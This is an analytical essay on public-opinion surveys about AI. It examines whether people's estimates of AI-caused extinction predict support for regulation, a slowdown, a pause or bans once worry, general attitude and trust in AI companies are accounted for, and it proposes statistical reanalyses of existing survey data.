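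A better test would mention a drawback for respondents themselves, such as waiting several years longer for new medical treatments. But any stated drawback makes answers depend on other beliefs too. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction may oppose a pause because they think China would build the dangerous system anyway. Pollsters should therefore mention different drawbacks, or none, to randomly chosen groups and check whether the link between estimates and support remains similar. YouGov's 2023 wording test suggests that adding arguments may do little to change total support.

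The answer format also matters. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to accept or reject three statements, between 82% and 86% agreed with each, while support for specific proposals such as pre-release testing and whistleblower protections ranged from 55% to 71%. The statements may have been more appealing, and they came without opponents' arguments, but some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. If the extinction question also asks for agreement, that tendency alone will create a correlation between the two answers.

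One of the three statements has a more serious flaw. It combines a claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI with a call for Congress to ensure this risk is addressed. The 84% who agreed were endorsing both a belief and a policy. Agreement would correlate with respondents' risk estimates partly because the policy question itself includes a claim about risk.

Naming particular dangers in a policy question causes a related problem. The mandatory standards option mentioned both bioweapons and AI that evades human control, so a voter could choose it out of fear of terrorists while thinking that AI will never act against people on its own. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. A policy question that describes only the measure avoids steering people towards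 one danger.

Rules, a slowdown, a pause and a ban also need separate questions and analyses. When the Future of Life Institute asked about them separately, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so more than a third must have supported both. Analysts can use separate questions to learn which measures people would accept, and a forced choice like the AI Policy Institute's to learn which they prefer. If an analyst averages the answers into a single score for "support for regulation", broad support for rules can hide a link between risk estimates and policy support that exists only for the pause. The survey that Bullock and colleagues used has separate scales for a slowdown and for bans. In September 2026, 68% of likely voters supported a proposal that combined a pause with a permanent ban, but an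 analyst can't tell from that result which part they wanted.

A suitable set of questions could ask how strongly people support or oppose each of these measures, "even if new medical treatments arrive several years later":

- a law requiring independent safety tests before companies release powerful AI
- legal limits on how fast companies develop more powerful AI
- a halt to developing more powerful AI until independent experts judge it safe
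- a permanent ban on AI that is far more capable than humans.

The four answers are easier to compare if every question states the same cost and uses the same five-point scale. Unlike a yes-or-no question, the scale also separates strong supporters from lukewarm ones. A small trial would show whether each question divides people. If 80% or more take the same side, pollsters could state a larger cost or make the policy stricter before running the full survey.

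## Testing the estimate against worry and general attitude

If a survey has suitable questions on extinction and policy, an analyst can compare people who are equally worried about AI, and equally positive or negative about it, but who give different extinction estimates. The closest published comparison is in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a report on Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey.

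### What the April 2023 survey found

Elsey and Moss recruited 2,523 US adults through Prolific, of whom 2,444 finished the survey and passed two attention checks. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so it should not have attracted people especially interested in AI. The table gives the main results, which they adjusted to match the US adult population.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
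| A pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose, 20% neutral, 4% don't know |
| A federal agency to regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines | 70% yes, 21% no, 9% don't know |
| Worry in daily life about the negative effects of AI | 72% little or none, 28% a fair amount or more |
| Extinction caused by AI within 10 years | 9% moderately likely or more |
| Extinction caused by AI within 50 years | 22% moderately likely or more |
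| AI becoming more intelligent than people | 67% moderately likely or more |
| Overall effect of AI | 48% more good than harm, 31% more harm than good, 19% even, 2% no opinion |

Elsey and Moss asked about worry and extinction separately to avoid the ambiguity of YouGov's question about concern. Analysts can therefore test one answer against the other.

To see which answers went together, they used Bayesian regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each link. Each model included several of the respondents' answers about AI, along with their age, race, sex, region, education, income and party. It treated the answers as ordered categories instead of equally spaced numbers. If the lowest category counts as zero, the effect of being *k* steps above it is:

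effect of category k = B × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)

B is the difference in the outcome between the lowest and highest categories, and each *s* is the share of that difference that comes from one step up the scale. The shares add up to 1, and the model estimates them from the data. If they were 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, moving from "not at all likely" to the next answer would account for 60% of the difference.

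This method suits a verbal scale, because nobody knows whether the step from "not at all likely" to "slightly likely" is as big as the step from "slightly likely" to "moderately likely". It can also pick up support that rises steeply at first and then levels off. Its main restriction is that the effect must go in one direction, so it would miss support that fell and then rose again.

With the other answers held constant, people who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely were more supportive of a pause, as were people who worried more and people who expected more harm from AI. Those who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. This is the best evidence available that extinction estimates predict support for a pause even after accounting for worry and general attitude.

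The results for an FDA-style agency were weaker. People who expected more good than harm from AI were again less supportive. Worry and extinction estimates were linked to support in the expected direction, but these links were not robust.

Extinction estimates were clearly linked to support for a pause but not to support for the agency. The belief account predicts this pattern, but it does not show that the two links differ in size. The agency question offered only yes, no and don't know, so its answers carry less information than the graded answers about a pause. Worry was also clearly linked to support for a pause but not for the agency. Only the general expectation of good or harm was clearly linked to both, which fits the attitude account at least as well. Views about federal agencies may also have affected the answers, since Democrats were more favourable to the agency than other respondents,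 while party made no clear difference to support for a pause.

The report's text describes the direction of these links but gives no coefficients. It also doesn't state how much variance the extinction answers explain beyond the other predictors, which could be five percentage points or a small fraction of one.

Respondents also rated the likelihood of extinction in words rather than percentages. Only 22% called extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely, so much of the comparison is between people who chose "not at all likely" and people who chose "slightly likely". It cannot show whether someone who would say 30% supports a pause more than someone who would say 5%. The survey also had no question about trust in AI companies, which Bullock and colleagues included among their predictors.

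Elsey and Moss also used worry as an outcome. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was strongly associated with worry. Expecting extinction had a weaker association, and expecting AI to surpass human intelligence had a weaker one still. The researchers suggested that harms such as job loss are easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may dwell on these harms because they feel able to do something about them. If so, most everyday worry about AI is about something other than extinction, and people's worry and their extinction estimates are different enough to compare.

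### How far general attitude goes on its own

To be useful as a predictor, an extinction estimate has to improve on what a simpler question already predicts. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how well one such question predicts views on regulation. Between February 17 and March 20, 2026, the centre asked 1,330 US adults what impact AI would have on the country over the next ten years, and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it.

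| Expected impact of AI | Respondents | Too little regulation | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 84 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| Somewhat positive | 154 | 47% | 46% | 8% |
| Equally positive and negative | 420 | 57% | 36% | 6% |
| Somewhat negative | 264 | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| Very negative | 292 | 83% | 5% | 12% |

The share who say "too little" is 40 percentage points higher in the most negative group than in the most positive, compared with a 24-point gap between Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%). More than half of the 40-point difference is between people who expect an even balance and those who expect a somewhat negative impact. Strength of opinion makes little difference among people who expect a positive impact or among those who expect a negative one, although the figure for the most positive group has a margin of error of about 14 points.

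These questions don't mention extinction. If a survey had asked only for extinction estimates, and people who dislike AI gave higher ones, it would have found a similar gradient even if the estimates reflected no separate belief about extinction. But when the groups are weighted by their share of the population, even a 40-point gap means that expected impact accounts for only about 10% of the variation in who says "too little" (a correlation of about 0.3). Most of the variation is left unexplained, so an extinction estimate could still improve the prediction.

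A much larger survey found a similar result. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated AI from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk), and rated their agreement that AI requires regulation, also from 1 to 7. Those on the risk side agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation than those on the opportunity side, by 0.63 points after controls for country, age, education, income, political ideology, knowledge of AI and several other characteristics. That gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the same as the gap in agreement between people with high and low education. All the predictors together explained 15% of the variation in agreement.

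People who chose the midpoint, 4, on the risk question supported regulation less than people on either side of it, scoring 0.21 points below those who saw AI as an opportunity. This may be because inattentive respondents choose the middle of every scale. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and the two questions had the same seven-point format. Neither a straight line nor a model in which support can only rise with perceived risk would describe these answers accurately.

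The same survey included an experiment in which respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation, and specified who would make the rules and whether those rules would be national or international. People who saw AI as more of a risk more strongly preferred safety over innovation, but their risk perceptions made less difference to their views on who should regulate or at what level. So perceived risk seems to go with wanting regulation to aim at safety, and not simply with approving of government control in general. But the question about risk contrasts it with opportunity, so it measures general attitude, and someone could answer "always a risk" while thinking only of unemployment.

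### Whether extinction is a separate belief

If people hold a distinct belief about extinction, their answers about it should be at least partly independent of their answers about other dangers. The evidence suggests that, for much of the public, they are only slightly independent.

Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* reports a survey of about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. The share who worried only a little or not at all fell from 72% in 2023 to 56%. About half of the sample also rated their agreement with statements of different positions on AI. These included the views that AI poses severe dangers, that it should be developed faster, and that ethical problems such as bias should take priority over more speculative harms.

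People who agreed that AI poses significant danger also tended to agree with the statement that played down speculative harms, although activists often treat these positions as opposed. Worry correlated positively with agreement with every risk-related statement, and agreement with faster development correlated negatively with all of them. Rethink Priorities suspected that the answers reflect a broad tendency to be concerned about many risks of AI. That is close to the attitude account, but the survey did not ask for a probability of extinction or use regression to predict support for a policy.

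Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) did ask for probabilities in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023, 396 US registered voters used a slider from 0% to 100% to estimate the likelihood of 18 outcomes "in the next decade or two", including human extinction, loss of privacy, terrorist attacks and a financial meltdown. Voters who thought one of the catastrophic outcomes likely also tended to think a financial meltdown likely, with correlations above 0.5. The 118 AI researchers who took the same survey rated the different risks more independently. Both groups used the same sliders, so the answer format alone does not explain why the voters' estimates were correlated.

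This dataset allows a test closer to the ideal than the published analysis. The voters who estimated extinction risk also chose between accelerating AI progress, maintaining its pace, slowing it down and pausing it indefinitely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared the preferences of voters and researchers, but did not report whether voters with higher extinction estimates were more likely to want a slowdown or a pause. They made the anonymised answers public, so another researcher could check.

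To control for general pessimism about AI, an analyst could average the 15 sliders that do not concern extinction, civilisational collapse or AI taking over governments. If the belief account is right, the extinction estimate should still help to identify people who want a pause with this control included. The analyst could also replace the extinction estimate with the estimate for loss of privacy. If that predicted support for a pause equally well, the extinction estimate would probably be just one expression of general pessimism among many.

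Once weighted to resemble all registered voters, the sample is only about as informative as a simple random sample of 140 people. A standardized coefficient for the extinction estimate would then have a margin of error of nearly 0.2, so the data could reveal a strong link but not rule out a modest one. The survey also has no question on worry.

### How a single worry question can mislead

The most likely false positive comes from measuring worry with a single rough question. An invented example shows how large the error can be.

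Suppose that one general attitude to AI drives policy support, and that the extinction estimate and a question about worry are both rough measures of that attitude. A question's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its answers that reflects what it is meant to measure, while the rest is noise. Let the reliability be 0.5 for the estimate and 0.6 for worry, and let the attitude have a correlation of 0.6 with policy support. Each question's correlation with the attitude is the square root of its reliability, so the three correlations that an analyst would see are:

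- estimate and support: √0.5 × 0.6 = 0.42
- worry and support: √0.6 × 0.6 = 0.46
- estimate and worry: √0.5 × √0.6 = 0.55

With two predictors, this gives:

coefficient of the estimate = (0.42 − 0.46 × 0.55) / (1 − 0.55²) = 0.24

The correct coefficient for the estimate is zero, because only the attitude affects support. The estimate gets a coefficient of 0.24 because the worry question misses part of the attitude, and the estimate captures some of that missing part. Adding the estimate to worry raises the variance explained from 22% to 26%, so knowing the estimate does improve the prediction of support. But this improvement is not evidence of a separate belief about extinction.

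A larger sample would narrow the margin of error, to about 0.04 with 2,444 respondents, but it would not correct the figure, so an analyst would be very confident in a wrong result.

The assumed reliabilities are realistic. A second Annenberg Public Policy Center report, published in August 2026 under the same title as the first, covers people surveyed in both February–March and June–July. Among the 1,089 who rated AI's expected impact on the country both times, the two answers correlated at 0.64. The question's reliability may be somewhat higher, since some people will have changed their minds in between. Extinction estimates are probably less reliable, given how much they vary with the question's wording and format.

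The same objection applies to the April 2023 result. Elsey and Moss controlled for both worry and expected harm, which is better than controlling for only one. But if each control measured the general attitude with a reliability of 0.6, the extinction answer would still get a false coefficient of 0.17. Both the belief account and the attitude account therefore predict a positive link in their model.

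One remedy is to ask several questions about worry and average the answers, because the noise in different questions partly cancels out. If each of *k* questions has a reliability of 0.6 and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of the average is:

reliability of the average = 0.6k / (1 + 0.6(k − 1))

The table shows how the false coefficient in the example shrinks as the analyst adds questions.

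| Worry questions | Reliability of their average | False coefficient of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

Scales of this length are practical. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes to AI, combined eight questions about situations such as an AI robot recommending cancer treatment. The scale's reliability, judged by how consistently people answered the questions, was 0.87. A control with that reliability would reduce the false coefficient in the example to about 0.10. But eight questions with nearly the same wording would share some errors, making their average less accurate than its apparent reliability suggests.

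Averaging reduces the error without removing it. A *latent-variable model* goes further by treating the attitude as something that no question measures perfectly, and using the correlations between questions to work out how much noise each contains. Suppose that the analyst has three worry questions like the one above. Any two of them have a correlation of 0.6, which shows that each has a reliability of 0.6. Dividing a worry question's correlations with the other answers by √0.6 then removes the effect of its noise:

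- estimate and attitude: 0.55 / √0.6 = 0.71
- attitude and support: 0.46 / √0.6 = 0.60

When the corrected attitude replaces worry in the regression, the estimate's coefficient becomes (0.42 − 0.60 × 0.71) / (1 − 0.71²), which is zero apart from rounding. It would be above zero if the estimate had a link of its own.

The correction works only to the extent that the worry questions and the estimate reflect the same attitude. Someone may be relaxed about privacy and jobs but alarmed about losing control of AI. If people have separate attitudes towards everyday harms and catastrophe, and the worry questions cover only everyday harms, the estimate will still reflect the attitude towards catastrophe after the correction. Whether to call that attitude a belief about extinction or a general dread of powerful AI is partly a matter of definition, but a few questions about other catastrophes, such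 as AI-assisted terrorism, would help to tell the two apart.

Elsey and Moss's data would allow a limited version of this analysis, with worry and expected harm as two measures of one attitude. It would be worth doing because it could show whether people's estimates of extinction risk still predict support for a pause after the correction.

### When controlling for worry hides a real effect

People's estimates of extinction risk may affect their support by changing how worried they are, which would make worry a *mediator*. The estimate's coefficient can then fall to zero when the model includes worry, so a zero coefficient does not show that the estimate doesn't matter.

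A mediator and a shared cause can produce identical data. In both rows below, every answer is perfectly reliable, the estimate correlates with worry at 0.5, and worry correlates with support at 0.6.

| What happens | Correlation of estimate and support | Coefficient after controlling for worry | Effect on support of raising the estimate by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate causes worry, and worry causes support | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 standard deviations |
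| Worry causes both the estimate and support | 0.30 | 0 | None |

No regression on a cross-sectional survey, which questions each person once, can distinguish the two cases, however many respondents it has.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, provide a real example of how an intermediate variable can account for the link between two others. They analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which answers help to predict which others. They let the data determine most of the arrows but ruled out some in advance, such as those from opinions about AI to age or voting intention.

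In the resulting network, fear that AI will become uncontrollable leads to support for legal requirements only through people's views of the European Union's proposed AI rules. Among people who strongly agreed that they had this fear, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Support for legal requirements was 93% among people who thought the rules were not strict enough and 73% among those who thought they were too strict.

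An analyst who controlled for views of the EU rules would therefore find almost no link between fear and support for legal requirements. But thinking the rules are too weak is itself a policy view, and perhaps the one that fear is most likely to produce, so it is hardly a rival explanation for wanting regulation.

The overall link was small. The study's percentages imply that about 91% of the most fearful respondents and 88% of the least fearful wanted legal requirements. Since 90% of all respondents wanted them, there was little variation to explain. People were divided far more evenly on whether the rules were strict enough, so that question is the better outcome to study.

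Cremaschi and colleagues also published scores for the importance of each predictor, which are more useful for ranking predictors than for judging how well they predict individual answers. By these scores, fear of uncontrollable AI accounts for 87.7% of the variance in views of the EU rules. Views of the EU rules account for 32.9% of the variance in support for legal requirements, and fear accounts for only 0.4%. The links are much weaker when the usual measure of variance explained is applied to the answers themselves. Fear then accounts for about 9% of the variation in who calls the rules not strict enough, and views of the rules account for less than 5% of the variation in support for legal requirements. The fear question also has the same flaw as YouGov's question about concern.

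General attitude raises a similar problem. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% has good reason to say that AI will do more harm than good, so the answer about harm partly reflects the extinction estimate. Controlling for general attitude, as Elsey and Moss did, may therefore remove some of the effect of the belief along with the effect of the attitude. The link they found between belief in extinction risk and support for a pause is stronger evidence because it remained after this control, though measurement error could still account for it.

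The two errors can also occur together. Suppose the estimate affects support entirely through worry, as in the first row of the table, but the worry question has a reliability of 0.6. The estimate's coefficient after controlling for worry is then 0.14, which is less than half of its full effect of 0.30 but more than its true effect apart from worry, which is zero. An analyst who saw only the 0.14 might reasonably conclude that the estimate has a modest effect separate from worry, and would be wrong about both the size of the effect and how it works.

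Better survey questions can reduce the overlap. A survey could ask how much people worry about AI's effects on jobs, privacy and education, instead of about AI as a whole, because those worries are less likely to result from a belief about extinction. To measure general attitude, it could ask, "Leaving aside any risk to human survival, do you expect AI to do more good or more harm?" Some people will ignore the instruction, but a high extinction estimate would no longer be a good reason to answer "more harm".

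## Testing the estimate against distrust of AI companies

Testing whether distrust of AI companies fully explains the link between risk estimates and policy support requires comparing people who trust the companies equally but see different levels of risk. Elsey and Moss could not make this comparison, but Bullock and colleagues could because they used the 2023 supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a series run by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation.

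The study found that people who saw more risk in AI were considerably more likely to want it slowed or banned, even among people with the same trust in AI companies, governments and AI itself. But its measure of risk combines extinction with lesser harms, so it does not show how much extinction estimates contribute to that support.

### What the AIMS supplement asked

The supplement surveyed 1,099 US adults from several commercial panels between May and July 2023. The sample closely matched the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. Bullock and colleagues averaged the answers to related questions into six scores, each from 1 to 7.

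| Score | Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a slowdown | Support for public campaigns to slow AI development; support for government regulation that slows it; opposition to such regulation (reversed) | 4.79 |
| Support for bans | Bans on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such systems, and on developing sentience in AI | 4.71 |
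| Trust in AI companies | Trust in the companies behind AI systems; whether the creators of language models put safety over profits; whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions | 3.34 |
| Trust in government | Trust in governments' part in AI systems; whether governments have the power to regulate AI; whether they can enforce the rules | 4.24 |
| Trust in AI | Trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI | 3.91 |
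| Perceived risk | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction; whether it may harm the respondent, people in the USA, and future generations | 4.56 |

Neither policy score measures support for a pause, since a slowdown is milder and the bans have no end date. Some people may also want to ban sentient AI because it could suffer, whether or not they think AI threatens human survival.

One of the trust questions, whether an AI's creators can control all its future versions, overlaps with perceived risk. People who doubt this may be expressing a belief about how AI could cause extinction, and not only a low opinion of the firms. Adjusting for their answers could therefore remove part of the effect of that belief. The question about safety and profits measures distrust more cleanly.

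### How trust and risk predict support

Bullock and colleagues fitted three models for each policy score. The first used only demographics, political orientation and how often people came across AI. It explained 8% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 6% for bans. The second model added the three trust scores, and the third added perceived risk. The table gives the standardized coefficients from the second and third models.

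| Predictor | Slowdown, before adding risk | Slowdown, after adding risk | Bans, before adding risk | Bans, after adding risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Variance explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Among people with the same trust scores and background, a risk score one standard deviation (1.62 points) higher goes with about 0.8 points more support for a slowdown and almost one point more for bans. These are large differences on a seven-point scale.

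With no other predictors, the coefficients for perceived risk would equal its raw correlations with support, which are 0.60 for a slowdown and 0.64 for bans. Controlling for trust and background therefore reduces the coefficient by just under a fifth for a slowdown and by about a twelfth for bans. If distrust were the main reason that perceived risk and support are correlated, the reductions would be much larger.

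The company-trust coefficient changes far more, halving for a slowdown and becoming too small to distinguish from zero for bans. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may affect support mostly by changing how risky people think AI is. But the results would look the same if seeing AI as dangerous made people trust its makers less, and a cross-sectional survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

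Similarly, conservatives are more supportive of bans in the first model, with a coefficient of 0.11. That coefficient falls to 0.04 and is no longer statistically significant once trust and risk are included.

The order in which the predictors enter affects how much each seems to explain. Because trust came before risk, it received the credit for all the variation that the two share. The published correlations make it possible to calculate the result for either order, leaving out demographics:

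| Variation explained | Slowdown | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| By perceived risk alone | 36% | 41% |
| By the three trust scores alone | 27% | 17% |
| By all four together | 44% | 44% |
| Only by risk | 17 points | 27 points |
| Only by trust | 8 points | 3 points |
| By either | 19 points | 14 points |

Perceived risk explains 17 percentage points of the variation in support for a slowdown beyond what trust explains, while trust explains only 8 points beyond what perceived risk explains. Another 19 points could be attributed to either. For bans, trust adds very little to what perceived risk explains. Perceived risk is therefore the better predictor of support for both policies, but a large part of its predictive power for a slowdown overlaps with that of trust.

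### Removing company trust alone

The published models control for three kinds of trust at once. A *partial correlation* can isolate company trust. It is the correlation between two answers after removing from each the part that a third answer predicts:

partial correlation of x and y, given z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

Trust in AI companies has a correlation of −0.39 with perceived risk and −0.41 with support for a slowdown. With company trust held constant, the correlation between risk and support for a slowdown is:

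(0.60 − (−0.39) × (−0.41)) / √((1 − 0.39²) × (1 − 0.41²)) = 0.44 / 0.84 = 0.52

The correlation between company trust and support for bans is −0.26. The same formula gives the other three figures below.

| Correlation | Raw | After removing the third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and slowdown, given company trust | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Risk and bans, given company trust | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Company trust and slowdown, given risk | −0.41 | −0.24 |
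| Company trust and bans, given risk | −0.26 | −0.01 |

Among people who trust AI companies equally, those who see more risk are still much more supportive of both policies. Among people who see the same risk, those who distrust the companies are somewhat more likely to want a slowdown, but no more likely to want bans. One possible reason is that a slowdown mainly addresses careless companies, while people who want to ban smarter-than-human AI may think even a careful company should not build it.

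These results depend on the signs of the correlations, which readers can check against the regressions. With the signs used here, the correlations reproduce the final models' coefficients to within 0.05, even without the demographic controls. They would not match this closely if trust in companies correlated positively with support for a slowdown.

The check is worthwhile because the preprint seems to contain copying errors. It lists an average of 4.84 for the question about controlling future versions, the same as for one of the government questions, but the overall company-trust score of 3.34 implies about 3.4. The coefficient for exposure to AI in the final slowdown model is also identical to the one for trust in government. Neither affects the figures for perceived risk.

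### Why trust in government has the opposite sign

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government more support restrictions more strongly, but this positive link appears only when the model includes the other kinds of trust. The raw correlations between trust in government and support are practically zero, at −0.05 for a slowdown and −0.01 for bans.

Among people with the same level of trust in AI companies and in AI itself, those who trust governments more are more supportive of restrictions. The raw figures don't show this because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.50) and AI (0.39), and both are associated with less support, which cancels out the difference.

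"Faith in government" here mostly means belief in governments' power to regulate and enforce, which is the subject of two of the three questions. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, its coefficient in the final models was just 0.08 for both policies, although its raw correlations with support were negative (−0.28 and −0.20). The coefficients for perceived risk rose slightly, to 0.51 and 0.61, so the main result does not depend on how they measured trust in government.

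An analyst should still include a question about governments' ability to regulate, to identify people who think extinction likely but expect regulation to fail.

### Why perceived risk is not an extinction estimate

Only one of the four questions in the risk score is about extinction, and it drew the least agreement. The average answer was 3.86, just below the neutral midpoint, compared with 4.39 for personal harm, 4.94 for harm to people in the USA and 5.07 for harm to future generations. The wording explains some of the difference. Respondents judged whether AI "may be" harmful but whether it "is likely to" cause extinction, and it is much easier to agree that something may happen than that it is likely.

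The published results give little evidence about which of the four answers produces the link with support. The combined score would have its published correlation of 0.60 with support for a slowdown if each of the three harm questions had a correlation of 0.60 and the extinction question only 0.30. It would also have that correlation if the extinction question had a correlation of 0.65 and each of the others 0.47. Extinction would be the weakest predictor of the four in the first case and the strongest in the second.

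In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, their own report on the survey, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) combined the three questions about other harms into a "perceived threat" score and put extinction in a separate score for existential risk. The existential risk score also included questions on whether humanity can control powerful AI and whether AI safety is among the world's most important issues. That grouping has its own drawback, because calling AI safety one of the most important issues is close to supporting action on it.

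The extinction question also has the weaknesses of any agree-or-disagree statement, and it gives no date.

The survey also did not measure worry about AI in general. The trust-in-AI score partly captures people's general attitude to AI, since someone who dislikes AI is unlikely to say they trust chatbots and robots. But a person can distrust a chatbot's answers without worrying about AI, so part of the coefficient for perceived risk may still reflect general worry.

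People who tend to agree with any statement may also have inflated the coefficients. All four risk questions and all three ban questions ask for agreement, and none is reversed. The slowdown score includes a reversed question, and the answers suggest a mild tendency to agree. Average support for regulation that slows AI (4.90) and average opposition to it (3.40) add up to 8.30, while perfectly consistent answers would add up to 8.

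This could explain why perceived risk has a higher coefficient for bans than for a slowdown. The difference of 0.10 has a margin of error of about 0.06, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two policies are also about equally popular, so a difference in popularity can't explain it. We would expect a stronger link with bans, the more drastic measure, if belief in the risk drove support, but also if respondents had a habit of agreeing with survey statements.

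### A reanalysis that could isolate extinction

Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues published the individual answers to their *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* so that other researchers can test their own predictions. Anyone could use these answers to separate extinction from the other harms without running a new survey.

The analyst would start with a model that contains the demographic controls, the trust scores and the three harm questions, each as a separate predictor. Adding the extinction question would then show whether people who think extinction is likely support restrictions more than others who expect the same harm and trust the companies equally. It would be sensible to run the model with and without the question about controlling future versions of AI.

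Support for a pause could be the outcome measured, because the supplement also repeated two of YouGov's 2023 questions about a six-month pause, one with the open letter's argument and one with the critics' case. It also repeated YouGov's question about concern that AI will end the human race. The data can therefore show, at least for this sample, how much concern and support for a pause overlap, which YouGov did not publish.

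The survey is large enough to detect a small effect. For one added predictor, the approximate number of respondents needed is:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − R²) / added variance explained

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% *power*). R² is the variance explained by the full model, here about 46%. To detect an increase of half a percentage point:

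N = 7.84 × 0.54 / 0.005 ≈ 850

With 1,098 respondents, the published models have a nearly 90% chance of detecting an increase of half a percentage point in explained variation. If the other predictors account for about half the variation in answers about extinction, this small effect corresponds to a standardized coefficient of 0.1, and someone two points higher on the seven-point extinction question would be only about 0.16 points more supportive of a slowdown.

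But an increase in the variance explained would not be enough to show that belief in extinction risk is distinct from a general sense that AI is dangerous. The four risk questions have a combined reliability of 0.88, which implies an average correlation of about 0.65 between them. Even if the extinction question were just another rough measure of that general sense of danger, as good as the other three, those three would not capture it fully. Adding the extinction question to them and the trust scores would therefore still raise the variance explained by about 0.8 percentage points for a slowdown and 1.3 for bans. Both increases would be highly significant in a sample of this size.

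The analyst therefore needs a comparison, and can get one by entering each of the other risk questions last in turn. If the extinction question adds about as much as the question about harm to people in the USA, it probably reflects general concern about AI. An increase of two or three points, well above those from the other questions, would favour the belief account. An increase of less than half a point would count against it, because the extinction question would then predict support less well than an ordinary question about harm.

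The analysis also needs to control for the tendency to agree. The supplement asked whether people had heard of AI companies and systems, including three invented names. The number of invented names a person claims to recognise is a rough measure of careless or overly agreeable answering. The analyst could also run the model with only the reversed question about slowing AI as the outcome, because a habit of agreeing would weaken that question's link with perceived risk instead of strengthening it.

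The same data could show whether risk and distrust reinforce each other. Someone who thinks extinction is likely if developers are careless may see no need for a slowdown if they trust the companies to be careful, but has a stronger reason to want one if they distrust them. If so, the link between extinction answers and support should be steeper among people who distrust the companies, and a single coefficient for everyone would hide this. Such differences are usually harder to detect than the main link, so a null result from about 1,100 people would not rule one out.

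No published study seems to have done this reanalysis.

### What newer surveys add

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples that answered Sentience Institute's AIMS survey in November and December 2024. One sample of 1,099 adults came from Ipsos and other panels, like the 2023 sample, and the other, of 1,510, came from Prolific. The report does not use trust and perceived risk to predict policy support, but it is relevant to the evidence from Elsey and Moss because they recruited through Prolific.

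The Prolific sample scored 0.30 points lower than the other sample on perceived threat, and fewer of its members supported a ban on developing sentient AI (57% compared with 66%). Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not explain the gap in perceived threat and, if anything, should have made the Prolific sample score higher. Elsey and Moss adjusted their results to match the US population, but their figures for perceived risk may therefore still be too low.

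The link they found between extinction estimates and support for a pause may still hold, because two samples can differ in their average answers and still show the same correlation between those answers. An analyst could help settle this with the 2024 data by comparing the correlation between perceived threat and support for a ban on sentient AI in the two samples.

*2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports another AIMS wave in 2025, along with a new supplement, but gives no results from either. If the new supplement repeated the questions on extinction and company trust, the reanalysis could use data two years newer.

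Lundgren and Tallberg's study, the largest recent one with a question on confidence in technology companies, does not support the idea that distrust makes people want regulation. With perceived risk and other characteristics held constant, people with high confidence in the companies agreed slightly more that AI requires regulation than people with low confidence, by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. The margin of error runs from −0.02 to 0.29, which almost rules out a negative link like the one Bullock and colleagues found between trust in companies and support for a slowdown.

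The difference between the questions could explain this. Someone who trusts technology companies can accept that AI needs rules, as most people do, and still object to slowing the companies down. Careless answers may also have contributed, since people who choose the same point on every scale would make the link more positive.

Trust did make a difference when Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose between government regulation and self-regulation by companies. People who trusted the companies still favoured government, but only slightly. An earlier US study by David and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, likewise found that people who trusted technology corporations more preferred more self-regulation. Distrust of companies may therefore affect who people want to make the rules, and whether they want a slowdown, more than whether they want any rules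 at all. If so, controlling for distrust matters most when the outcome is support for a slowdown or a choice between government and industry.

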